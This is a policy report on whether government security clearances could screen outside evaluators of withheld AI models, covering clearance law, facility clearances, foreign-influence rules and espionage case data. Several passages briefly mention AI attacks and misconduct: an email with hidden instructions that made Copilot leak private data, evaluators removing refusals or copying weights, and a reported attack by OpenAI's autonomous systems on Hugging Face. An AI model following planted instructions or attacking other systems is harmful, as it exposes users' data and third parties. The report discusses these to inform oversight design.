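# Security clearances as a way to vet outside researchers who work with withheld AI models

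## What a security clearance is and which researchers it would screen

A security clearance is a government's formal finding that a person can be trusted with classified information, which is information the state believes would harm national security if disclosed. In the United States, federal employees, soldiers and the staff of many private contractors hold clearances, and a large corps of investigators and adjudicators decides who gets and keeps them. Leading AI companies withhold some of their most capable models from the public, either because testing is unfinished or because they think the models would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Unless outsiders can examine such a model, the public has to rely on the company's account of how it behaves. Some outsiders therefore need access, and the question is whether the clearance system, or some part of it, could choose them well.

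AI companies now mostly decide which outside researchers can work with their withheld models. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four organisations whose staff would study its models from inside the company. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by the nonprofit lab Transluce, its staff get six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only. OpenAI must approve each person beforehand and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, but the announcement doesn't describe a screening procedure or standard of proof. Government testers also depend on the companies for access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that Britain's AI Security Institute would not get to test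 OpenAI's and Anthropic's new models.

Evaluators think testing only publicly available models comes too late, although it would avoid the problem. OpenAI has given outside groups early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*, and for GPT-5 those groups examined deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking, among other things. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) goes further and argues that outsiders need access to unfinished models, which developers guard most closely. It cites incidents that arose well before there was a final version to test, such as the 2026 attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

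### Who the outside researchers are

An outside researcher is anyone who studies a model for safety, security or science but is not employed by its developer. The best known work for small specialist evaluation organisations. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study for the British defence think tank RUSI, lists several. METR measures how far a model can carry out substantial general-purpose tasks. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Irregular focuses on cybersecurity.

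Outside research groups can get very close to a developer's secrets. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR their most capable internal models and raw chains of thought, the unedited working text a model writes before it answers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.

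Academics pose a different vetting problem. They often have no contract with the developer, their research groups include people from many countries, and their job is to publish. Independent security researchers look for flaws in products, sometimes without an invitation. In early 2025, as Hurel and colleagues recount, researchers at Aim Security Labs discovered that an email containing hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak private data. Some independent researchers work for a firm, while others work alone and have no employer to vouch for them. Government testers are the easy case because an agency can put its own staff forward for clearance.

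### Query access and access to internals

A researcher with query access can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. Access to internals lets the researcher read or change the model's weights, the numbers set by training that in effect are the model, or its activations, the values it computes while handling a particular input. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) put log-probabilities, the likelihoods that a model assigns to possible next words, in a middle tier between the two. They favour deeper access because queries alone can miss a dangerous ability.

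The ways a dishonest researcher could misuse a model depend on the kind of access they have. Charnock and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who wants to mount a cyberattack and uses a "helpful-only" model, a version without the usual refusals. Query access is enough for that. Evaluators have good reason to ask for such versions, because a model that refuses a task gives little evidence of whether it could do it. A dishonest researcher could also train a second model on the first one's answers, a technique called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this to its models, though through the ordinary commercial service and not a research programme. Distillation takes a great many queries, which the developer can count, and it produces an imitation of the original model, not a copy.

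Someone who copies a model's weights can run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot see what they do, and train away its refusals. Closing their account afterwards would not stop them. The case for background checks is therefore much stronger for researchers who access a model's internals than for those who only query it. But access to internals need not mean possession of the weights. Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces that let evaluators analyse activations without receiving the weights, and Transluce's staff will work on devices that OpenAI provides on its own site. Developers have to rely less on a researcher's character when such containment works well.

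### How a person gets a clearance

A person needs a sponsor to apply for a security clearance. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a RAND guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, explains that a government agency or cleared contractor must request the clearance because the person's duties require classified information. *Frequently Asked Questions and Common Misperceptions*, also by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, adds that the person must be a US citizen. Many outside researchers, such as a lone security researcher or a professor who studies unclassified models, would have no sponsor, however good their character, because they have no classified duties.

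A sponsored applicant fills in a long questionnaire, and some also give fingerprints. Higher clearances require more detail, and leaving out a fact can hurt an application more than the fact itself would. The agency first checks the applicant's credit, identity and citizenship and searches law-enforcement databases. Some agencies then issue an interim clearance.

The next step is a background investigation, in which an investigator verifies the answers, collects records and, where the level calls for it, interviews the applicant and people who know them. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency carries out more than 95 percent of these investigations. An adjudicator, a trained official at the sponsoring agency, then decides the case by weighing the completed file against published guidelines. Some intelligence and law-enforcement agencies add a polygraph, but most do not. One agency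 may also accept a risk that another refuses.

A successful applicant must sign a non-disclosure agreement and complete any required security briefing before seeing classified information. The person then undergoes continuous vetting, with automated checks covering terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, crime, credit, public records and matters specific to the agency. Cleared people must also report certain changes in their own lives and worrying behaviour by others. Continuous vetting is replacing an older system in which the government reinvestigated people every five to ten years.

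Clearance levels reflect how much harm disclosure could do. Disclosing Confidential information could cause "damage" to national security, Secret information "serious damage", and Top Secret information "exceptionally grave damage". A further label, Sensitive Compartmented Information, covers particular bodies of intelligence that only some holders of a Top Secret clearance may see.

### What the adjudicator looks at

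Adjudicators in every agency use the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually called SEAD 4. The Director of National Intelligence issued them as Security Executive Agent, the head of clearance policy. They replaced guidelines that the Department of Energy dates to 1997. The thirteen guidelines, lettered A to M, fall roughly into four groups.

| Group | Guidelines | Examples of a concern |
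|---|---|---|
| Loyalty and foreign ties | Allegiance to the United States (A), foreign influence (B), foreign preference (C) | Support for espionage; a relative or business partner abroad whom a foreign state could exploit |
| Weaknesses that cloud judgment or invite pressure | Sexual behavior (D), financial considerations (F), alcohol (G), drugs (H), psychological conditions (I) | Unpaid debts, unexplained wealth, compulsive gambling |
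| Honesty and respect for law | Personal conduct (E), criminal conduct (J) | Lying on the questionnaire; a pattern of minor offences |
| Record with information and computers | Handling protected information (K), outside activities (L), use of information technology (M) | Leaking an employer's confidential documents; entering a computer system without permission |

The adjudicator considers the "whole person", good and bad, including how long ago something happened and whether the person has changed. *Security Clearance Guidelines in Brief*, by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, tells applicants that no single issue disqualifies anyone automatically. That is nearly right, but an appendix to the guidelines, which carries out an act of Congress, forbids agencies to clear anyone who currently uses controlled drugs unlawfully, and allows no waiver.

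For outside research, the more important rule is that the adjudicator must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. This makes sense when refusing a good applicant only means that another applicant gets the job. It fits less well when the applicant is one of a few people able to find a dangerous flaw in a model, because the rule gives no weight to the risk that nobody else will find it.

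Three of the guidelines also bear on researchers' work. Guideline K covers companies' proprietary information as well as government secrets, so a past leak from an AI company would count. Under Guideline M, unauthorised entry into any computer system is a concern, which is a problem for people who learned security research by probing systems they did not own. Under Guideline L, the broadest of the three, paid or voluntary work for any organisation that analyses or publishes material on "protected technology" can raise a concern, and that may include AI evaluation groups. None of this would normally disqualify an applicant, since a security office can review the activity and find no conflict, but applicants have to explain the same experience that makes them useful.

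### Why a clearance alone opens nothing

A clearance alone does not entitle a researcher to see any particular secret. Walsh and colleagues give three conditions for access: the person is eligible, the sponsoring agency has granted the clearance, and the person has a validated need to know the specific information. An engineer cleared for work on submarines has no need to read files on satellites, and trying to read them counts against the engineer under Guideline K. The need-to-know rule limits how much any one untrustworthy person can take.

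For a withheld model, "need to know" would depend on whether the study requires the weights or could be done with queries alone. The government controls classified information and decides who needs to know it. When the secret belongs to a company, the company would decide, whatever clearance the researcher held.

The complaints about OpenAI's November programme are mostly about this second decision. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts the scheme with the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist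 for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Even if the government had cleared every assessor, all of these limits would have remained.

Organisations need their own clearance, called a facility clearance, which is the government's decision that a company, university or nonprofit may handle classified work. Despite its name, it covers the whole organisation. Facility clearances are part of the National Industrial Security Program, which safeguards classified information that governments release to contractors, licensees and grantees, according to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*. Like a person, an organisation cannot apply on its own; an agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor it for classified work. The government then examines who owns and runs the organisation, including any foreign control over it, and requires its key managers to hold clearances.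 An evaluation group without a facility clearance cannot sponsor its own researchers.

### Four harms, and the ones clearances were built for

A developer or government might vet outside researchers to prevent theft for a foreign state, careless exposure, misuse of the model by the researcher, or publication that the developer dislikes. People who argue about vetting often don't distinguish between these aims, though a check that helps with one may do nothing for another.

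Clearances were designed chiefly to stop theft for a foreign state, which is also the right concern for a model's weights. The guidelines on allegiance and foreign ties address this directly. Those on debt and sexual behaviour address it indirectly, since a person with large debts or a damaging secret is easier to recruit. But the Security Executive Agent concedes that "There is no positive test for allegiance, but there are negative indicators." An adjudicator can find reasons for doubt, but someone who gives none will pass, whatever their intentions.

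Clearances also address carelessness, through the briefing, the reporting duties and the guidelines on protected information and computers. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues class this as accidental exposure, caused by human and technical errors and weak protections. Meta did not mean to publish the model, but people seldom upload files there by accident, so one might equally call the leak a failure to choose or bind the recipients. Their other example is a clearer case of carelessness, in which a contractor for Anthropic left a folder of guidance for training the company's AI open to anyone. Investigating the contractor's staff would probably not have prevented this, but checking how the contractor stored its files might have,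 and the rules for cleared contractors cover storage.

The clearance system is poorly suited to screening for misuse. It exists to stop information getting out, but a capable model is also a tool that does work for its user. A cleared researcher who used a helpful-only model to break into a bank would not have leaked any secrets. The guidelines on honesty and crime are relevant to this risk only in a general way, and continuous vetting might detect an arrest after the damage was done. The developer's logs of what the researcher typed would be far better evidence, and reading them doesn't require a clearance system.

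Embarrassing a developer does not in itself harm national security, and developers deal with embarrassing publications by contract. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, and OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information from Transluce's report. Apollo's terms are more protective on one point. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). The non-disclosure agreement that cleared people sign covers classified information, so it would add little to such contracts where the model is unclassified. A clearance could still indirectly affect what researchers publish. If access depended on keeping one, a researcher with a critical finding about a "protected technology" would have to consider Guideline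 L and the requirement that adjudicators resolve any doubt against the researcher.

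## What the rules allow when the model itself is not classified

Security clearances control access to classified information, and a commercial AI model is ordinarily not classified, no matter how dangerous its developer believes it is. The company built it with its own money and protects it as a trade secret. A researcher who wants to study a withheld model therefore faces a legal obstacle to getting a clearance before any background check begins.

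*Executive Order 12968* (Federal Register, 1995) sets the rules on who may hold a clearance. An agency may clear people only if they need classified information for a "lawful and authorized governmental function". The order covers "employees", which it defines to include consultants, contractors, licensees, grantees and anyone else who acts on an agency's behalf, as the agency's head determines. People outside government can therefore qualify, but most outside researchers do not because they are not working for an agency.

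The order also bars agencies from requesting or approving more clearances than their work requires, and from clearing people merely so that they can move about a controlled area. A developer that wanted clearances as a general mark of trustworthiness would be asking for something close to what the order prohibits. An official who knowingly and willfully grants eligibility in breach of the order risks reprimand, suspension without pay or removal. The order does allow a clearance with a fixed expiry date for a temporary need, such as one classified project. That would suit a six-week evaluation, but only if the evaluation involved classified information.

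Withheld models usually don't fall into the government's lower category of protected material either. This category, "controlled unclassified information," covers sensitive material that the government creates or possesses, or that someone else creates or possesses on its behalf. The definition in the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (32 CFR Part 117, 2020), the rulebook for cleared contractors, excludes information that a private organization holds in its own systems and that did not come from an agency or from someone acting for one. A developer's weights would normally fit that exclusion.

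### What an organisation needs

*Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a section of the same rulebook, the Code of Federal Regulations, sets the conditions for a facility clearance. The sponsor can act as early as the bidding stage, but only if the organisation requires classified information to meet a legitimate need of the US government or a foreign government. The organisation must also exist under US law, be located in the United States and have a record of honest dealing.

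The managers who must hold clearances are the senior management official, who is responsible for the whole operation; a facility security officer, who runs security day to day; and an official in charge of detecting insider threats. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures*, all of them must be US citizens unless the circumstances are exceptional. In a small organisation, one person can fill more than one post. Anyone else with power over the organisation must get a clearance, or the board must pass a formal resolution excluding them from classified matters.

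An organisation cannot prepare by clearing its staff in advance. Under the rulebook, contractors may not build up a "cache of cleared employees" and may request clearances only for their own employees and consultants. So a developer with a facility clearance could not clear visiting evaluators just by naming them. It would have to engage them as consultants, whom the rules treat as its employees for security purposes, or sponsor their organisation for classified work. Engaging evaluators as consultants is hard to reconcile with using them as an outside check.

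The last large condition concerns foreign ownership, control or influence. The government considers an organisation under such influence when a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide matters in its management in a way that could expose classified information or harm the performance of a classified contract. That power can come through a contract or a say in who sits on the board, as well as through shares.

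An applicant declares its foreign ties on a standard form, the *SF 328 Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (Economic Development Administration copy, 2026). An organisation must disclose whether it got 5 percent or more of its revenue or gifts from any single foreign person in its last fiscal year, or 15 percent or more from foreign persons together. It must also disclose foreign contracts, grants and debts, and managers who hold positions with foreign persons or act as their consultants. A "yes" leads to a review rather than automatic rejection. The cognizant security agency, the federal body that oversees the contractor's security (the Defense Department for most contractors), weighs the source and extent of the influence, the sensitivity of the information and any record of espionage against the United States. If it finds the organisation to be under foreign influence, the organisation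 cannot get a clearance until measures to contain that influence are in place.

### Making the evaluation a classified contract

An agency can sponsor an outside group for a clearance to study an unclassified model if the work requires classified information that the agency supplies. For example, the Department of Energy could hire an evaluation group to test whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The group would ask the model questions based on classified weapons data and judge the answers against that data, so the department could sponsor it. The arrangement need not be a procurement contract, because the rulebook's definition of a "classified contract" also includes licences, grants and other agreements that require access to classified information.

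The agency controls most of this arrangement. It decides whom to hire, what to classify and who needs to know the classified information. It can also end a person's access when it decides the need has passed, and under Executive Order 12968 that decision is conclusive. But it does not control the model. Its contract with the evaluator would not oblige a developer to hand anything over, so the arrangement also needs a separate agreement with the developer.

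Individuals do not need a facility clearance if they work for the agency directly, because the industrial security rulebook does not cover an agency's own consultants, whom the agency clears under its own procedures. A university researcher could see classified test material this way even if the university had no facility clearance. The government may soon do this on a larger scale. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on June 5, told the Office of Personnel Management to start work within 120 days on an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of talent from outside government. The reservists would support federal work on AI and national security as needed. The memorandum does not specify whether they would hold clearances, which models they would see or whether they could publish what they found. Because they would be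 supporting the government's own work, the plan would do little for a researcher who wants to remain independent.

Government testers already work on withheld models in classified settings. The main testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the Center signed new agreements in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that support testing in classified environments. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on still-unreleased models, and developers frequently gave it versions with reduced or removed safeguards.

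The participants NIST describes in this work are from government. Evaluators from several agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its founding members in 2024 as the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies. Ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories belong to it, and contractors run most of those laboratories, so cleared contractor staff may well do some of the testing. But neither NIST announcement names a private evaluation group as a participant. The Center has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and NIST's page on the renamed body lists its tasks as making voluntary agreements with private developers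 and evaluators and leading *unclassified* evaluations. On paper, private evaluators seem to belong on the unclassified side.

Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported in August that the White House had settled a voluntary framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects government communications, has a key part in the testing. Its deputy director wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were participating, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. The White House had still not released the framework in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders could not check whether it allowed for contractors.

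Under a classified contract, the agency would decide how much of an evaluator's work the public saw. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, November 2026) reported that the Center had no permanent leader, that its staff were reporting to the White House and that it had stopped publishing its research. An outside group with such a contract might learn a great deal about a model and be unable to tell anyone. The public would then rely on the government's account of the model instead of the company's.

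### Classifying the model or its outputs

The government could instead classify the model itself. Anyone who wanted to study it would then need a clearance, even without classified test questions attached. Executive Order 13526, which succeeded *Executive Order 12958* (Federal Register, 1995), governs classification today. It requires that the government own the information, have produced or commissioned it, or control it. An official with classifying authority must also find that disclosure could be expected to damage national security. A powerful hacking model might easily meet the damage requirement, but a model that a company trained for its own customers would normally not meet the requirement of government ownership or control.

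The government can meet that second test by being a customer. NSPM-11 allows agencies to use versions of commercial models customised for them, and a version trained on classified data for an agency could certainly be classified. This helps with the study of government versions, but it does not cover the model that the same company withholds from the public for its own reasons.

Outputs are easier to classify than weights. If an agency pays for a test, the report is produced for the government, and the agency can classify it. A model's answers can also raise classification problems when they match existing secrets. If a model trained only on public sources produces a correct detail of a warhead's design, a tester with the relevant clearance who marks the answer "correct" confirms a secret. That mark needs protecting even where the company's computers generated the answer. This is a good reason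 to have cleared people score answers in a few fields, above all nuclear weapons, but not a reason to clear someone who is studying whether a model deceives its users.

The only close precedent for model weights is nuclear information. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, data about the design of nuclear weapons, the production of the special material they need and the use of that material to produce energy are "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified them. No official needs to decide to classify a particular document, whoever wrote it or paid for it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The Act therefore covers private work, which the ordinary classification order largely does not. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires access authorisations for employees of some of its private licensees.

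The nuclear rules contain something like a clearance for outsiders. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, people can apply for an "Access Permit" to see Restricted Data on civil uses of atomic energy that they need for their business or profession. A similar permit for AI would solve the sponsor problem, because researchers could apply based on their own work without having to do a job for an agency.

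Applying the nuclear born-secret rule to AI models would take an act of Congress. If the weights of certain models were secret from the moment they were created, the developer's own staff, many of them foreign nationals, would need clearances before any visitors could get them. The law would also be hard to reconcile with selling the model to the public, and most withheld models are headed for some kind of release. The courts might reject it too. In 1979 the government got an injunction to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case when similar information appeared elsewhere. No appeals court decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional when applied to people who worked from public sources. A ban on sharing weights could fare better because weights are less like speech than a magazine article is, but that is also untested.

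The public measures of 2026 treat commercial models as unclassified. NIST's renamed Center has a mandate for unclassified evaluations, and the published text of NSPM-11 contains no instruction to classify a company's model. The memorandum does provide for a classified annex within 90 days, but its contents are unknown.

### Vetting people for companies without clearing them

Agencies could also vet people for a developer without using the clearance system. NSPM-11 provides a basis for this. It directs the heads of the NSA, the Defense and Energy departments and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the country's most advanced AI technologies. The partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, joint exercises in attacking AI systems, and "assisting with personnel vetting". The 120-day deadline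 was October 3, 2026.

The legal requirements are light. A check does not require classified information, a sponsor or a facility clearance, and a foreign national would be as eligible as a citizen. An agency would tell the developer what it could about a person, and the developer would decide whether to give that person access, since the memorandum uses the word "assisting" and only willing companies take part.

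The memorandum does not define vetting, set a standard of proof or specify who should be checked. "Personnel" most naturally means a company's own staff, although nothing prevents a company from asking about visiting evaluators too. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally bars agencies from disclosing records about a citizen or permanent resident without written consent, so researchers would probably have to sign a release. Companies cannot get the financial and travel records that cleared people let investigators obtain, because under Executive Order 12968 an agency may pass them only to other parts of the government. The same order authorises agencies to investigate people in the United States at the request of foreign governments, with the person's consent, but it has no matching provision for companies, so an agency would need some other authority to run full background investigations for a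 developer.

In practice, the government's help might amount to checking names against counterintelligence files and passing on a warning. This would be useful because a developer can check a researcher's degrees and publications but has no way to learn that a foreign intelligence service has been cultivating them. That is the one thing about applicants that the government is much better placed to know. However, the researcher might be turned away because of a warning that nobody will explain, without the right of review that someone denied a clearance has.

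As of early December 2026, no agency or company appears to have announced a vetting partnership. The memorandum put the AI Security Center in charge of the NSA's share of the work, and the center now seems to be called the Super Intelligence Security Center. In October it joined other agencies in releasing guidance on incidents during the testing of AI models (NSA, 2026), but that guidance advises organisations and does not vet their staff.

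### A ten-person non-profit with a British director

A hypothetical American non-profit illustrates the difference between a classified contract and informal vetting. It has ten staff and tests models for dangerous abilities. Its director is a British citizen, and $1 million of the $3 million it spends each year comes from one donor abroad.

Suppose an agency wants to hire the non-profit for classified tests. It meets the conditions of having a sponsor and being an American organisation, but its director is not a US citizen. If the director only sits on the board, the board can pass a resolution excluding them from classified information. If the director runs the organisation, that resolution is hard to pass honestly, because it must state that the person is not in a position to harm the organisation's work on classified contracts. A US citizen with a clearance would have to replace the director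 as senior management official, which a ten-person group built around its founder may not want. Unless the director received one of the rare Limited Access Authorizations for non-citizens, they could not see the classified part of the group's own results.

The foreign donor's $1 million is a third of the non-profit's budget, well above the disclosure form's threshold for a single foreign source, which is 5 percent, or $150,000. The non-profit would need an income of more than $20 million for the gift to fall below that threshold. It has no shareholders, so remedies designed for foreign owners, such as handing the voting rights to cleared Americans, do not apply. For other kinds of foreign influence, the measures in the Code of Federal Regulations include reducing or diversifying foreign income, changing the agreement with the foreign party, showing that the organisation could survive without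 the money, and separating the team that does the classified work. The agency might accept a donor with no say over the research, but it would be more concerned about one who could appoint a board member or whose withdrawal would close the organisation within a year. The non-profit would probably also have to list a research contract with Britain's AI Security Institute on the form. An older version of the form from the General Services Administration (GSA) also required organisations to declare non-citizens among their directors and officers.

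Two kinds of limited clearance might help. The first covers a single, narrowly defined contract, and an agency can ask for it if it explains its compelling need and accepts the risk in writing. The second is for organisations that cannot or will not contain foreign influence. Managers other than the security officer may then be foreign, but they must be citizens of the country the influence comes from, and that country must normally have an industrial security agreement with the United States. This exception could work if the donor were British too, but it fits poorly if the donor is, say, Brazilian.

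Unclassified contracts have avoided these requirements, but they may not for much longer, at least at the Defense Department. *Foreign-Owned Defense Firms Take Note* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Venable, describes a rule the department proposed on May 7 that would extend the checks on foreign influence to unclassified contracts and, in some cases, to commercial ones.

If a developer wanted the same ten people to study a withheld model, it could ask an agency for help under NSPM-11 and send their names, with the consent of those who must give it. The director's nationality would not disqualify anyone, and no form would require information about the donor. The agency might mention the donor if it had reason to worry, and the developer could consider that along with everything else it knew. The group could begin work as soon as the developer was satisfied, and would keep its director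 and its money. It would have no duty to appoint a security officer or undergo continuous vetting or inspections unless the developer wrote one into its contract. The group could do this work only if the company it was assessing invited it.

### The case for cleared contractors

One argument for giving the work to organisations that already have facility clearances is that they work under security rules far stricter than any evaluation group's contract with a developer. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures*, a cleared contractor must run a programme to detect insiders, train its staff, and inspect itself at least once a year, with a senior manager certifying the result to the government. Federal inspectors also visit, sometimes unannounced, and can examine any area or container under the contractor's control. A contractor that can't or won't protect classified information can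 lose its clearance and the business that depends on it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) also requires contractors to brief staff who handle secret communications material on three federal statutes that make disclosing it a crime.

Most of these protections apply to classified information, not to the contractor. Government inspectors look at how a firm protects classified material, and even the handling of controlled unclassified information is formally outside the programme. Their visits would therefore do little to protect an unclassified model on another server in the same building. Someone who leaked the model's weights could be prosecuted for stealing trade secrets, as anyone could, but not for breaking the classification rules. To get the same safeguards, a developer would have to write them into its own contract with the firm. A firm that already runs a security programme for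 classified material would find them easier to meet than a newcomer would, but this advantage is smaller than the list of rules suggests.

Another objection to requiring clearances is that most evaluators have never held a classified contract. The people who know how to test these models work largely at small research groups and universities, which had no reason to seek a clearance. Restricting access to cleared firms would favour defence companies that know how to protect secrets but may know much less about how models misbehave. These companies also depend on government business, so they may not be the best judges of a model that an agency is keen to use.

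Pairing the two kinds of organisation might work better. A cleared firm or a national laboratory could hold the classified questions and score the answers, while an uncleared group designed the rest of the tests. The cleared partner would have to be the prime contractor, because the Code of Federal Regulations requires a prime contractor to hold a facility clearance even if only its subcontractors see classified information. A contractor also may not use its facility clearance for advertising or promotion, which is a complication for anyone who hopes developers will use clearances to recognise trustworthy evaluators.

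## What vetting has caught and missed: spy cases and screening tests

A developer that wanted to vet evaluators the way governments vet people for secret work would need to know how well that method identifies untrustworthy people. The evidence comes from cases of Americans who spied, most of whom held clearances, and from research on screening tests. The best studied of these tests is the polygraph, or lie detector, which records breathing, pulse and sweating while a person answers questions. Nearly all of this evidence concerns people who gave information to a foreign state, so it is a poor guide to researchers who might misuse what they study, like Bruce Ivins, the army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters.

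### The Defense Department's count of spies

In 1985, the FBI arrested John Walker, a Navy radioman who had been betraying codes for about 20 years. A commission then called for proper research into personnel security, and in 1986 the Defense Department founded its Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC). *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017) analyses the 209 espionage cases that PERSEREC had gathered up to 2015.

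The centre's researchers worked from press reports, biographies and published case histories, looked for missing details in agencies' investigative files, and coded each case using a written guide. They counted people convicted of espionage or a closely related crime. They also counted people who defected, died, received immunity or pleaded guilty to a lesser crime, if the evidence of spying was clear. The set includes only US citizens, so it omits foreign nationals who stole secrets in the United States. It also omits undiscovered spies. Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues (2019) have since widened the centre's project to all publicly known cases of people deliberately removing Defense Department resources without permission.

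| Clearance when the spying began | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held a clearance | 51 | 50 | 37 | 138 |
| Held none | 12 | 21 | 29 | 62 |
| Not known | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 68 | 74 | 67 | 209 |

Two-thirds of the spies held a clearance when they began. This share doesn't measure how often vetting fails, because people without access to secrets have little to sell and seldom become spies. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many would-be spies the system turned away, but there is usually no evidence that someone who never got a clearance would have spied.

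Known spying by clearance holders is rare. Thirty-seven cleared Americans began spying between 1990 and 2015, about three every two years, while several million people held clearances. The rate may be so low because vetting works, because hardly anybody wants to spy, or because many spies remain undiscovered, and researchers can't tell which from case files.

The share with clearances fell from 75 percent in the first period to 55 percent in the last, partly because the centre changed what it counts. The newer cases include more people who broke export laws or acted as unregistered agents of a foreign government, and they often need no classified information. Herbig also separates out 186 "classic" spies, most of whom gave or tried to give national security secrets to a foreign government. Of these, 134 held a clearance at the start, ten drew on a former clearance, and 20 worked through an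 accomplice who had access.

A facility clearance is only as reliable as the inspections behind it, as the case of Randy Jeffries shows. Jeffries was a messenger for the Acme Reporting Company in Washington, a cleared contractor that transcribed secret testimony for Congress and federal agencies. He had no clearance and had worked there for two months when he took classified pages meant for destruction and offered them to the Soviets. The company had lied to government auditors about its procedures, and inspections had missed that it left torn-up secret documents in an open dumpster. The auditors changed their methods afterwards.

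One person in the set, John Reece Roth, was rather like an outside researcher. Roth, an emeritus physics professor at the University of Tennessee, worked on an Air Force drone project whose contract barred foreign nationals from the technology. Despite warnings, he brought in graduate students from China and Iran, and he took project documents to China to present the findings. He received four years in prison. Roth had no clearance and wasn't working for a foreign intelligence service. He was doing what professors normally do, but the law forbade it on this project, so screening him for disloyalty would probably have missed the risk.

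### People who meant to spy before they were cleared

Herbig's figures show which clearances people held when they began to spy, not when they first intended to. Few people seem to have sought a clearance in order to spy, though their number has to be pieced together from individual histories. Charney (2014), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, holds that organisations occasionally hire someone who is hiding an intention to spy, but that spies more commonly turn after they are hired, under the pressure of circumstances.

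The exceptions did great damage because they spied for so long. Cuban intelligence recruited Kendall Myers and his wife Gwendolyn in the late 1970s and told him to find a job in Washington with access to secrets. The State Department eventually cleared him to Top Secret, and the couple spied for three decades. Cuba recruited Marta Velazquez in 1983, when she was a graduate student. She became a government lawyer in 1989 and sent Top Secret information to Havana during the 1990s. Larry Wu-tai Chin appears to have begun working for the Chinese Communists in the 1940s. The CIA hired him in 1952, and he wasn't convicted until 1986.

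The government has caught a few such people before they were cleared. Glenn Shriver, a young American, took money from Chinese intelligence officers and applied to the CIA, which was still vetting him when the FBI arrested him in 2010. He got four years in prison. Edward Buchanan, an Air Force student, offered secrets to the East Germans and Soviets in 1985, while his Top Secret clearance was still being processed, and planned to deliver them once it came through. Investigators caught him in a sting operation before it did.

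These rare cases matter more than the common kind for an evaluator on a six-week visit. Over a career, an employee may fall into debt, quarrel with a supervisor or begin a compromising relationship. A visitor has much less time to change, so most of the danger lies in what the visitor already intends on arrival. Continuous vetting hardly helps with that, and the initial investigations cleared Myers, Velazquez and Chin.

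Foreign intelligence services also start only a minority of these cases. Fischer, in *Espionage by the Numbers*, analysed 148 offenders up to 1998 for the Defense Security Service, then the Defense Department's security agency. Of the 140 she could classify by both age and route into spying, 87 volunteered, 24 were recruited by family or friends, and 29 were recruited by a foreign service. Heuer, in *The Insider Espionage Threat*, looked only at people with clearances and put the share who volunteered, or joined a friend who had, at about 75 percent over the preceding 20 years. Someone who intends to volunteer but hasn't yet would not be in the counterintelligence files that agencies might check for developers under NSPM-11.

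### Montes, Ames and Teixeira

Ana Montes was already working for Cuba when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985. Velazquez had met her at graduate school the year before and recruited her. In March 1985 the two travelled secretly to Cuba for training. Whoever approved Montes evidently did not know about the trip. She became the agency's leading analyst on Cuba, and her reports to Havana over some 17 years seriously damaged American intelligence.

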